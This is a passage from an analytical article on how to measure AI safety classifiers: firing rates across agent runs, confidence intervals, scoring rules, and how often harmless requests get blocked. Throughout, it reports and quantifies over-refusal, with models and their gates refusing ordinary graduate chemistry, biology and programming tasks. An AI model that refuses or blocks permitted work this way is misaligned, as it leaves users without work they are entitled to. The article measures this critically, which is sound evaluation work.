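The firing rate also depends on which stage is counted, and a higher escalation rate doesn't necessarily mean more refusals. An earlier cascade by Cunningham and colleagues escalated about 10% of traffic and refused 0.036% of queries, while their final one escalated 5.5% but refused 0.050%. The same paper describes a similar system at OpenAI, whose first stage is a fast classifier that decides whether content relates to biology. On a biology benchmark, that stage should fire on nearly every question, even if the second stage lets them all through.

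### From steps to whole runs

According to a help page from Anthropic, its classifiers check every user request to Fable 5. An AI agent may send dozens of requests to complete one task, so a small chance of a firing on each one can add up. Let *p* be the chance that the gate fires on a given step, and *n* the number of steps in a run, meaning one attempt at a task. If the steps are independent, the chance that the gate never fires is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

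share of runs with at least one firing = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 0.5% chance per step and 50 steps, this is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%.

| Firing rate per step | Runs affected, 10 steps | Runs affected, 50 steps | Runs affected, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

The same formula helps compare the rates from January and June. If a typical session had 20 queries, which is only a guess, a gate that fired independently on 0.05% of queries would fire in about 1% of sessions. The change of unit from queries to sessions would then explain a factor of about 20 in the apparent hundredfold difference between 0.05% and 5%. Fable 5's broader policy and larger safety margin could explain the remaining factor of five.

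Steps are rarely independent, though, so firings tend to cluster in a few runs. An agent fixing a security flaw will mention the flaw at nearly every step, while one formatting a spreadsheet may never mention the gate's topic. A gate that reads the whole conversation may also keep firing after a suspicious passage appears.

For a given rate per step, the gate affects a smaller share of runs when its firings are clustered. Suppose that 5% of tasks involve security, and the gate fires on 10% of the steps in those tasks and never in others. The average rate is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5% per step. Nearly every 50-step security run will have a firing (1 − 0.9^50 is 99.5%), so the gate affects about 5% of all runs. If every step had the same 0.5% chance of a firing, it would affect about 22%.

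The same firing rate per step can correspond to very different shares of affected runs. If the gate fires on 0.5% of steps and each run has 50 steps, it fires an average of 0.25 times per run. The share of runs affected could then be as high as 25%, if no run had more than one firing, or as low as 0.5%, if the gate fired at all 50 steps of every affected run. A rate per step is therefore a poor substitute for counting affected runs, and an evaluator who has the log can easily report both.

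Clustering also changes how much the firings can lower the score. Forty firings in one run can make the model fail at most one task, while one firing in each of 40 runs can make it fail up to 40. The overall loss formula therefore needs the share of scored units (questions or whole attempts) on which the gate fired.

### Intervals, and what zero firings can show

The gate often fires too few times for the usual 95% interval (the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) to be reliable. For one firing in 1,000 items, the formula gives −0.1% to 0.3%, but a firing rate can't be negative. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method avoids this. Its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number of firings or fewer would be 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that number or more would be 2.5%. In the same example, it gives about 0.003% to 0.56%.

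With more firings, the two methods largely agree. Sharma and colleagues used the usual formula for their error bars. If we treat their 19 extra refusals as a simple count out of 5,000, that formula gives a range of 0.21% to 0.55%, and the exact method gives 0.23% to 0.59%. The true increase in refusals on that traffic could therefore have been anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

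Both methods assume that every item is a fresh, independent draw, which repeated attempts at the same task are not. If the gate fires on one attempt, it will probably fire on the next. Statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = total attempts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between firings on attempts at the same task, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. For Fable 5's firing rate of 20.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 95% interval is roughly 17% to 25% if *ρ* is 0. If *ρ* is 1, the 445 trials provide no more information than one trial of each of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and the interval widens to roughly 12% to 29%. *ρ* is presumably between 0 and 1, and one could estimate it from a log that identified the task behind each firing.

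If the gate never fires, the data still set an upper limit on the rate. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of no firings in *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

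If a gate never fires in n questions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its firing rate on similar questions is below about 3/n. For 1,000 questions, that limit is about 0.3%. The overall loss can't exceed the firing rate, so the safeguard also lowers the score on a benchmark of such questions by less than about 0.3 percentage points. To show that a gate fires on less than 0.05% of mathematics problems, an evaluator would need about 6,000 problems without a firing.

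A small sample can't show that the gate rarely fires. When the unnamed tester's 15 high-school mathematics questions all got through Fable 5's gate, the result was still compatible with a firing rate of up to 18% on such questions. The rule of three gives 20%, because the approximation is rougher for small samples. Repeated attempts at the same tasks don't help much either. If the gate had never fired in five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the cautious upper limit would be 3/89, or 3.4%, rather than 3/445, or 0.7%.

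The rule applies only to the population the test items came from. Suppose a gate fires on every biology request and nothing else, and 2% of users' requests concern biology. A test of 1,000 mathematics problems would produce no firings and an upper limit of 0.3%. That limit would be correct for mathematics, but the gate would fire on 2% of all requests, nearly seven times the limit. Adding more mathematics problems would only move the limit further below the rate users encounter.

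### Logging the firings

An evaluator who logs every request can later calculate a rate per request, attempt or task. One who logs only whether each task had a firing can't recover the others. For each request, a useful log records:

- the task, the attempt and the step;
- the date, and the gate's version if the company discloses it;
- the final decision, and which classifier made it;
- the model that wrote the answer;
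- how much of the answer the system had produced when the gate fired.

Where a fallback is recorded depends on the product. Anthropic's apps show a notice, its programming interface provides a record, and some of its other interfaces always use a fallback and emit a session event each time. These records are all outside the answer's text, so a script that searches answers for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss every fallback that produced a normal answer.

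According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, when Fable 5 refuses a request, the API returns a category that distinguishes cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A WaveSpeed writer triggered the cybersecurity classifier twice, once with a question about the structure of a log format and once with a question about an old, fully patched vulnerability. An evaluator who logs the categories can see which classifier accounts for most of the firings on a benchmark.

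Testing software can distort the count. If it retries a blocked request three times, one blocked step may appear as four firings. If it treats a block as a technical error and drops the task, the flagged tasks disappear from both the count and the denominator, and the measured firing rate falls to zero. A simple check is to send a harmless question that the gate has blocked before, such as one about biology, through the same software. If that firing doesn't appear in the log, a count of zero on the benchmark isn't evidence that the gate never fired.

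Besides its new classifiers, Fable 5 has the older ones that Anthropic uses on all its recent frontier models to block help with chemical and biological weapons. If an older classifier blocks a request outright, an evaluator who counts only fallbacks will miss it. Mythos 5 may have some of the same blocks. If so, they would lower both models' scores and not show up in the difference between them.

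### Separating the gate's refusals from the model's own

Most chat models refuse some requests even without a gate. An evaluator who counts every refusal as a firing will overestimate how often the gate fires, and may also blame the gate for wrong answers that the model would have given anyway.

Zhang and colleagues separated the gate's refusals from the model's own for gates that check a request before the model sees it. When such a gate fires, the system returns a fixed message and never runs the model, so a single response can't contain both kinds of refusal. They counted every response that exactly matched the fixed message as a gate refusal. Then they had a language model judge which of the remaining responses were refusals, and attributed those to the protected model. Anyone who has kept the responses from an old experiment can do this without new runs.

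They applied the method to harmful requests, using one text-reading gate, two open models and 100 prompts in each condition. They varied only what the gate could read:

| What the gate could read | Gate's refusals | Model's refusals | Gate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the actual request | 0 | All | 0% |
| The request as a deployed gate would receive it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| Extra information that no deployed gate would have | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

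All three settings would look identical in a results table that named only the gate, the models and the prompts. In the first, the gate contributed nothing, even though the system as a whole refused requests. In the third, the evaluators had in effect given the gate the answer. Zhang and colleagues registered two predictions based on this pattern, and both held in tests on 20 new combinations of conditions.

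The exact match is important because a looser search, for responses that merely resemble the fixed message, would count some of the model's own refusals as the gate's. In another of their tests, a judge classed all 100 responses as refusals with one gate and 91 of 100 with another. The first gate produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the second produced none of the 91.

The gate's share doesn't measure how much difference the gate makes, because the gate acts first and its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. In the third setting, the model's own refusals fell from at least 34 to about 1, largely because the gate had already stopped most requests. Measuring the difference requires a run without the gate, as in Sharma and colleagues' comparison. A single run in shadow mode provides both figures.

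Exact matching works less well for other designs. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier can stop an answer halfway, leaving a fragment that matches no fixed message, so the evaluator needs the recorded reason for the stop. Conditional steering makes the model write the refusal in its own words, and the evaluator can tell that steering caused it only from the gate's log. With a fallback, the weaker model may refuse the request. That refusal looks like any other, even though the stronger model might have answered if the gate had not fired.

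## Scoring the tasks on which the gate fires

An evaluator who knows which tasks triggered the gate still has to decide how to score them. If the system refused, there is no answer to mark. If a fallback model answered, the answer came from a model the evaluator didn't set out to test. There are three common rules:

- Count the fallback model's answer as if the named model had given it. The result is the blended score, which estimates what someone using the whole system gets.
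- Count every firing as a failure. The result is the strict score, which estimates how much of the benchmark the named model completes without help.
- Drop the flagged tasks and score the rest. The result is the unflagged score, which estimates how well the model does where the gate lets it work.

Let *r* be the firing rate, *u* the score on unflagged tasks, and *v* the system's score on flagged tasks when a fallback takes over. Then

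blended score = (1 − *r*) × *u* + *r* × *v*

strict score = (1 − *r*) × *u*

unflagged score = *u*

The blended score exceeds the strict score by *r* × *v*, which is the share of all tasks that the system solved with a fallback's help.

The overall loss from a safeguard is the unguarded model's score minus the blended score if the product has a fallback, or minus the strict score if it refuses instead. The unflagged score can't measure this loss because it covers only answers that the gate leaves unchanged.

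### Vals AI's paired scores

Vals AI calculated both blended and strict scores for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. For some benchmarks, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also gives the number of flagged tasks, so readers can work out all three scores.

The choice of scoring rule made the most difference on SRE Bench (presumably short for site reliability engineering, keeping online services running). A fallback model (Opus 5 or Opus 4.8) took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. The blended score of 22.90% corresponds to 60 solved tasks, and the strict score of 10.69% corresponds to 28. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and the system solved 32 of the 195 in which a fallback took part.

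| | Flagged tasks | Blended score | Strict score | Unflagged score | Score on flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% (28 of 67) | 16.4% (32 of 195) |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 69.6% (16 of 23) |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | About 40% (inferred) | 93.2% | 55.6% | About 93% | About 93% |

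So three evaluators could report that Fable 5.1 solves 11%, 23% or 42% of SRE Bench, and all of them would be right.

The scores of 41.8% and 16.4% come from different tasks, and the flagged tasks may be harder, so the difference between the scores does not measure the conditional loss. Measuring that loss would require running the same 195 tasks without the gate.

The 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are evidently three attempts at each of its 89 tasks. The gate fired on less than 9% of these attempts, so the blended and unflagged scores are close. The strict score is 6 points below the blended score because the system solved 16 of the 23 flagged attempts.

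GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, switching from the blended to the strict score moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Correct answers from the fallback, Opus 4.8, account for the 37.6-point difference between the two scores, so the gate fired on at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly by itself, so the gate fired on at most 44.4%. If Opus 4.8 was as accurate on the flagged questions as the system was overall (93.2%), the gate fired on about 40% of the questions (37.6 / 0.932).

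The same change of rule only moved Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The gate may rarely have fired on the index's tasks, or it may have fired more often, but on tasks that Opus 4.8 then failed. Either way, someone who looked only at the index would not know that the rule mattered so much on GPQA Diamond.

For Fable 5.1, the gap on the index was about 1 point. Scores on two legal benchmarks also changed, which is surprising because the safeguards are best known for blocking biology and cybersecurity requests. Legal Research Bench fell from 55.29% to 54.33%, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark fell from 6.67% to 5.83%. About an eighth of the tasks the system solved on the Harvey benchmark had involved a fallback.

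Some evaluators publish only a blended score and a firing rate. The strict score is then between the blended score minus the firing rate and the blended score itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a blended score of 53% with fallbacks on 9% of questions, so the strict score was between 44% and 53%. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% on the whole exam. If it did about as well on the flagged questions, it contributed about 4 points of the blended score, and Fable 5's strict score was about 49%. That would still be higher than Opus 4.8's score, but the bottom of the range is lower.

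### Comparing models on the same tasks

Dropping the flagged tasks changes the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 60 mathematics problems and 40 harder biology questions, and model A's gate fires on all the biology questions. Model A solves 54 of the mathematics problems, so it scores 90% when the flagged tasks are dropped. Model B has no gate and solves 57 of the mathematics problems and 20 of the biology questions, so it scores 77% overall. Model B leads by 95% to 90% on the mathematics problems, the only tasks both models attempted, but its overall score is 13 points lower than model A's because it includes the harder biology questions.

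The fix is to score model B on the same 60 problems. If both models have gates, the fair comparison uses only the tasks on which neither gate fired, which may be few.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) seems to use this kind of rescoring. The paper describes a benchmark of long professional tasks, most of which require an AI agent to operate desktop software as well as type commands. An agent has up to five hours for each task and passes only if it earns full credit. On the 152 public tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 24.0%, and Opus 4.8 15.8%.

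Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of the diverted ones. These rates average out to 22.0% only if the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks, not the reported 35%.

The task counts behind the percentages probably explain the mismatch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares Fable 5's 22.8% on untouched tasks with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's full score is 24.0%, so the 23.8% seems to be its score on the untouched tasks alone. If each task counts once, 101 is the only number of untouched tasks that gives both percentages, with 23 passes for Fable 5 and 24 for GPT-5.5. That leaves 51 diverted tasks, or 34% of the benchmark. Nine passes on those 51 tasks would give the reported rate of 17.6%.

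By these counts, Fable 5 passed 32 of 152 tasks, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 tasks, and the half task suggests that the figure is an average over repeated attempts. Sun and colleagues did repeat some runs. The reported 35% is therefore probably about right, and the 15% comes from combining single-attempt pass rates with a total averaged over several attempts.

| | 101 untouched tasks | 51 diverted tasks | All 152 tasks |
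|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with fallback | 23 (22.8%) | 9 (17.6%) | 32 (21.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 (23.8%) | 12 or 13 (about 25%) | 36.5 (24.0%) |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 16 (15.8%) | 8 (15.7%) | 24 (15.8%) |

These counts are reconstructions. The GPT-5.5 figure for diverted tasks comes from subtraction and could be off by a task or two. The Opus 4.8 row is based on reading the reported 15.8% as the score on the untouched tasks, but it could equally be the full score, which is also 15.8%.

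Anthropic's gate doesn't affect GPT-5.5, so that model's results can help show whether the diverted tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 did about as well on them as on the untouched tasks, so they were probably not much harder. Fable 5's pass rate was about 5 points lower on the diverted tasks, close to what Opus 4.8 achieved alone. This would be expected if the handover reduced the system to roughly the weaker model's level. But the standard error on 51 tasks is about 5 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

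The size of the loss also depends on whether unfinished work earns credit. On the benchmark's easiest group of tasks, Fable 5's pass rate was 7.4 points higher than Opus 4.8's (34.3% against 26.9%), but with partial credit its lead was 3.2 points (63.4% against 60.2%). The loss from replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 would therefore look more than twice as large in pass rates as in partial credit.

Agents have improved a lot since those tests. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a top pass rate of 45.9% on the 122 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark. A repeat of the comparison with current models would no longer depend on eight or nine passes among the diverted tasks.

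### What the second model inherits

Refusals often come after an agent has started work. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found this in most of the refusals it got from Fable 5.1 on several biology benchmarks. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a data file in a format common in cell biology. LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the gate. If so, an evaluator couldn't have predicted the firing from the task's instructions alone.

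A fallback model that takes over at that point gets only part of what the first model had. Any files the first model created are still on the machine, and the conversation still includes earlier commands and their results. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, what happens to the interrupted step depends on whether the developer's software streams the answer, meaning it receives the text as the model writes it. If it does, the fallback model continues from the text written so far. Otherwise, the system discards the partial answer and the fallback model redoes the step.

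In both cases, the fallback model doesn't see Fable 5's private reasoning, because Opus models can't read it and the API removes it. Opus 4.8 might find a half-written script and the output of four commands, with no record of which approaches Fable 5 had considered and rejected. It may repeat that work or misread the plan. But Fable 5 may already have done the hardest part. After a handover, the system could therefore do worse or better than Opus 4.8 would have done from the start.

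After a fallback, Anthropic's system sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If the gate fires at step 12 because of a passage about a virus, Opus 4.8 may still be formatting a table at step 40. The system doesn't guarantee this routing, though, and may try the original model again at any time, so the two models could alternate within one run.

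Those later steps have no handover marker in the answer, because no model refused them. The usage record still shows which model did each step, so an evaluator can work out when the gate first fired and how much of the output each model wrote. If the gate fires early, the run is mostly a test of the fallback model. If it fires near the end, the switch might barely affect the result, but both runs count as complete failures under the strict score.

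An evaluator can get a strict score for an agent in two ways. One is to run the model with a fallback and count every run with a handover as a failure, as Vals AI did with Fable 5.1. The other is to switch the fallback off. The first method may give a lower score than the named model would achieve without a fallback, because some agents retry after a refusal and might then finish the task.

### A benchmark that the gate blocks entirely

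Because Fable 5's gate fires on every ProgramBench task, there are no unflagged tasks left to score, and the strict score is zero.

The tasks are less alarming than the gate's firing suggests. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a model receives a working program without its source code, studies how it behaves, and writes a new program that does the same things. The paper distinguishes this from decompiling, which translates a program's machine code back into source code.

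Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its results. Mowshowitz gives those results as 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. If these ranges cover comparable settings, giving the whole task to Opus 4.8 lowers the score by about 5 points. For a developer who hasn't turned on the fallback, the safeguard lowers the score by the full 84 to 93 points.

Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, which circulated after the launch, says that Fable 5 completed 0% of ProgramBench and still topped its ranking. The refusals fit the other evidence, but the first place is doubtful, and Anthropic's results don't support it. A score of zero can't lead a ranking in which other models solved anything, so the ranking must have credited Fable 5 with another model's results. If those were Opus 4.8's fallback answers, Fable 5 should have roughly tied with Opus 4.8 and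 trailed Mythos 5. The ranking may instead have listed Mythos 5's score under Fable 5's name, since the two have the same weights. The article doesn't give a score that would show which model's results were used.

### Whose performance a blended score measures

The main argument for blended scores is that they measure the product people actually use. At launch, someone who asked Anthropic's own apps the GPQA Diamond questions could expect about 93% correct answers with the apps' automatic fallback, so the strict score of 55.6% would have been badly misleading. A score for the model without its safeguards would be no better for this purpose, because the public can't use that version.

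But a blended score also includes the fallback model's work. Of the 60 SRE Bench tasks that count towards Fable 5.1's blended score, 32 involved a fallback. The score could easily mislead readers about how capable Fable 5.1 is, or whether it is worth its higher price. The blended score minus the fallback model's own score on the same benchmark is more useful to a buyer. By this measure, Fable 5 was just over 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, at twice the price per token.

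The argument from users' experience also applies only to people who have a fallback. The strict score is closer to the performance that developers get when they leave the fallback off.

Blended scores can also change even if the model stays the same. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, reran its benchmarks after Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Fable 5's blended score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, while its scores on Mercor's professional-services tasks hardly changed.

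Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below Fable 5's original score. If newly flagged tasks lost those 20 points on average, the new classifier must have diverted about half the benchmark, which seems high. Perhaps the classifier mostly flagged tasks on which Fable 5 had an unusually large lead, or the handovers themselves lowered the score. Mercor could narrow this down by publishing a strict score and a firing rate for both dates.

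An evaluator's software can also determine which scoring rule applies without the evaluator noticing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how this happens in Inspect, the institute's tool for running evaluations. By default, a refused task usually scores zero, just like a genuine failure. A requested fallback works only through Anthropic's own interface. With other cloud providers or bulk requests, Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning, and an evaluator who misses the warning will report a strict score as a blended one.

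Inspect's count of fallbacks for each task includes those triggered by the model that grades the answers. If the grader has its own gate, a task may appear as flagged even though the model under test completed it without a fallback.

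## Measuring the cost to harmless requests

A gate that barely changes a benchmark score can still seriously hinder people whose harmless requests resemble dangerous ones. Developers often report a single false-positive rate for all their traffic, which can be very low even if the gate constantly blocks some users.

### Base rates

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a gate has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. In a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the gate fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 0.05% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 500. So about five in six firings (500 of 595) are on harmless requests.

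If *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

share of firings that hit harmless requests = (1 − *π*)*f* / ((1 − *π*)*f* + *πr*)

The share of flagged requests that are harmless depends heavily on *π*, which developers can only estimate. With the same gate, it would be about a third if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, and 98% if 1 in 100,000 were. So a detector isn't necessarily bad just because most of the requests it flags are harmless.

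When harmful requests are this rare, an evaluator can treat every firing on a random sample of traffic as a false positive and be only slightly wrong. In the example, this gives a false positive rate of 0.06% instead of 0.05%. The shortcut doesn't work on samples chosen to be close to the gate's topic, because more of those requests may be harmful.

A rate of 0.05% is only one harmless request in 2,000, but false positives rarely fall evenly. In this invented breakdown, the overall rate is still 0.05%:

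| Topic of harmless request | Requests | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level chemistry and biology | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| Everyday and school chemistry and biology | 19,000 | 152 | 0.8% |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 98 | 0.01% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

Half of the false positives fall on a thousandth of the requests. If ten researchers each sent 100 of the graduate-level requests, the gate would block each researcher about 25 times. Someone who sent 100 requests on other topics would have about a 1% chance of being blocked at least once.

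The average false-positive rate only loosely limits the rate for any one group. If the average is *f* and a group sends a share *s* of all harmless requests, the group's rate can be as high as *f*/*s*. A gate with an average of 0.05% could block every harmless request from a group that sends 0.05% of the total.

### Chemistry questions at two levels

Sharma and colleagues found such a gap in the chemical-weapons classifiers that raised refusals on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, which come from school and college exams, but 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA.

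Another test used 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry from WildChat. The model refused 3.6% of these by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Some of those blocks may have been correct, because the prompt used to select the conversations screened for chemistry but not for harmlessness.

Sharma and colleagues set no limit on false positives for expert chemistry, so their thresholds allowed the high GPQA rate. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits on other data, such as 5% on single-message WildChat conversations. They set similar limits for longer conversations and for a public over-refusal test set.

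They attribute the gap to the classifiers understanding too little chemistry to judge complex technical questions. To test this, they compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness to attacks. The comparison requires equal robustness because any classifier can have fewer false positives if it fires less often. Larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both sets of chemistry questions, which supports the explanation.

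However, the comparison fixed robustness at only 20%, which presumably means that each classifier caught a fifth of the attacks. The full system blocked 95% of attacks in its main test. Catching that many requires lower thresholds, where a larger classifier might help either more or less than it did at 20%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how large a classifier would have to be to bring the 26% down to an acceptable level.

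The training data may also explain part of the gap. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers on a list of harmless chemistry topics, mostly everyday or school subjects such as baking, cleaning products and high-school lab procedures. MMLU questions are closer to that list than GPQA questions are. In early experiments, the researchers reduced false positives by adding harmless topics that a previous version had blocked too often.

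Later classifiers lowered the average refusal rate. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026 refused 0.05% of production queries, but an average over all traffic can't show whether graduate-level questions are refused less often. For Fable 5's biology gate, Anthropic changed the training data by rewriting the classifier's rules in August 2026 to describe benign uses in detail.

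### Biology refusals in 2026

LatchBio has since measured refusals on biology tasks, running Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts on the day the model was released. The model refused all of the longest tasks and answered only 7 of 100 on a benchmark called TxBench-PP.

Refusals varied sharply by topic. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused questions about pathogens, such as how they evade immunity or resist drugs. It also refused some work with less obvious risks, including predicting how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug. It never refused tasks about zebrafish, mice or other model organisms, and it readily wrote code to clean data.

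Most refusals on the biosecurity tasks came almost instantly, so LatchBio suspects that a classifier blocked the prompts. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came mid-task, after a median of about 1,900 output tokens.

LatchBio deliberately included biosecurity tasks, so these figures aren't false-positive rates. They also don't measure how much worse the fallback model would have done. LatchBio couldn't properly compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 had answered fewer tasks and those tasks differed in difficulty.

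Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, had a set of sequences with known labels. They asked three Claude models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, using 482 safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 benign proteins. The models sometimes declined to give a verdict at all:

| Model | Declined, benign proteins | Declined, toxin stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 of 362 (37.6%) | 399 of 482 (82.8%) |
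| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 of 362 (6.6%) | 368 of 482 (76.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 362 | 0 of 482 |

It isn't clear whether the models themselves refused or a gate blocked the requests. Ali and colleagues identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help" in the reply. That wording suggests the model refused, but a block message from Anthropic's filter could contain the same words. In an earlier test, they recorded that the provider's filter blocked their requests to Opus 4.8, so a gate may have caused some of the refusals here too.

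Ali and colleagues reported Sonnet 5's false-positive rate on benign proteins under two scoring rules. Their original rule left out refusals, so it could easily have hidden them if used alone. It gave a rate of 0% on the 226 proteins the model judged. When they counted each refusal as a hazard warning, the rate became 37.6%.

The Opus 4.8 figure may also be unstable. In another run on a subset of the same proteins, the model declined 18 of 100 benign ones. If it had behaved the same way in both runs, it would have declined only 6 of the other 262. More likely, something changed between the runs, such as the model, a filter or the scoring software. The 95% interval for the 6.6% figure (4.2% to 9.4%) doesn't account for such changes. The prompt also asked for hazard screening, so none of these rates applies to ordinary biology questions.

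### What a false positive costs the user

A false-positive rate counts every firing equally, but users can lose very different things:

| Cost | When it happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The system refuses and has no fallback | How often the unguarded model would have answered well |
| A weaker answer | A fallback model answers | The difference in score on the same request |
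| Lost work | The gate fires partway through a task | Time and work before the firing, and how much the user can reuse |
| Delay | The user rewords the request, tries another model or applies for special access | Time until the user gets an acceptable answer |
| A silently worse answer | The system degrades the answer without telling the user | The difference from the unguarded model's answer |

Because of these differences, a gate with more false positives can do less damage. Suppose a model answers 90% of harmless requests well. Product A refuses 5 of every 1,000 harmless requests, so users lose 4.5 good answers on average (5 × 0.9). Product B sends 20 of every 1,000 to a fallback model that answers 70% of them well, so users lose 4 on average (20 × (0.9 − 0.7)). Product B has four times the false-positive rate, but its users lose slightly fewer good answers.

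When work is lost, the user's time is usually a larger loss than the money spent on tokens. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, so 1,900 tokens cost less than ten cents. The lost time matters more, especially if someone left an agent running overnight and found in the morning that it had stopped after four commands. LatchBio recommends switching on a fallback to avoid losing progress.

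An answer that is made worse without telling the user may do the most harm, because the user has no reason to check it or try another model. It also won't show up in complaints or refusal counts. The main objection to Anthropic's first safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing models was that it acted without telling the user.

When Anthropic made that safeguard visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. This may be because attackers can use visible interventions to learn which wordings get through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests. Users could at least see each false positive.

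### Reporting the worst group beside the average

A report should give both the average rate and the rate for the worst-affected group. For the invented traffic above, it could give a false-positive rate of 0.05% overall and 25% (95% interval: 22% to 28%) for graduate-level chemistry and biology. For Fable 5 at launch, it would give the earlier figures of under 5% of sessions on average and nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in Vals AI's tests.

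**Field.** People, or at least a model separate from the gate, have to label the topics. If evaluators define "biology" as whatever the biology classifier flags, the false-positive rate for biology will always be 100%. The categories also need to be narrow enough to separate requests that the gate treats differently. A single rate for biology would average LatchBio's zebrafish tasks with its pathogen tasks.

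Evaluators can compare languages by translating the same harmless requests into each one, so that differences in topic don't distort the results. Sharma and colleagues instruct their classifier to flag any conversation in which a user teaches the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. A linguist documenting a little-known language could therefore trigger a safeguard meant for chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues also instruct the classifier to flag unintelligible text, which may include text in languages the classifier handles poorly.

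**User group.** Sharma and colleagues' 5,000 conversations came from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, so the 0.38-point increase doesn't cover business customers or developers using the programming interface. Evaluators should also measure false positives per user, for example by reporting the share of users who had at least one and the number among the most affected 1% of users. If a company gives vetted users looser safeguards, evaluators should report the rate for those users separately.

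The same model can refuse far more often in one tool than in another. On LatchBio's SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent tool called Pi but 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 instead refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A rate measured in one tool may therefore be badly wrong for users of the other.

When evaluators look for the worst group, some small groups will look bad by chance. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 groups with 100 harmless requests each, and the true false-positive rate is 1% in every group. There is about a 60% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 4% or more. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the groups in advance and retesting the worst one on new requests.

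Requests within a group also need to differ meaningfully from one another. Ali and colleagues tested their own screening system on 288 legitimate gene-editing plans, and it refused none. They report an upper limit of 1.03% on its refusal rate if the plans are treated as independent. But 280 of the plans were identical except for the gene name, and all 288 came from three templates. They also report a limit of 63.2%, which treats the templates as the independent units.

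### Errors and deliberate breadth

Some harmless requests trigger the gate because the detector makes a mistake, and others because the developer chose to block them. Sharma and colleagues' GPQA result mostly reflects detector mistakes. Their policy covered chemical weapons and explicitly allowed ordinary chemistry, so a better detector would have let those questions through. In contrast, Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5.

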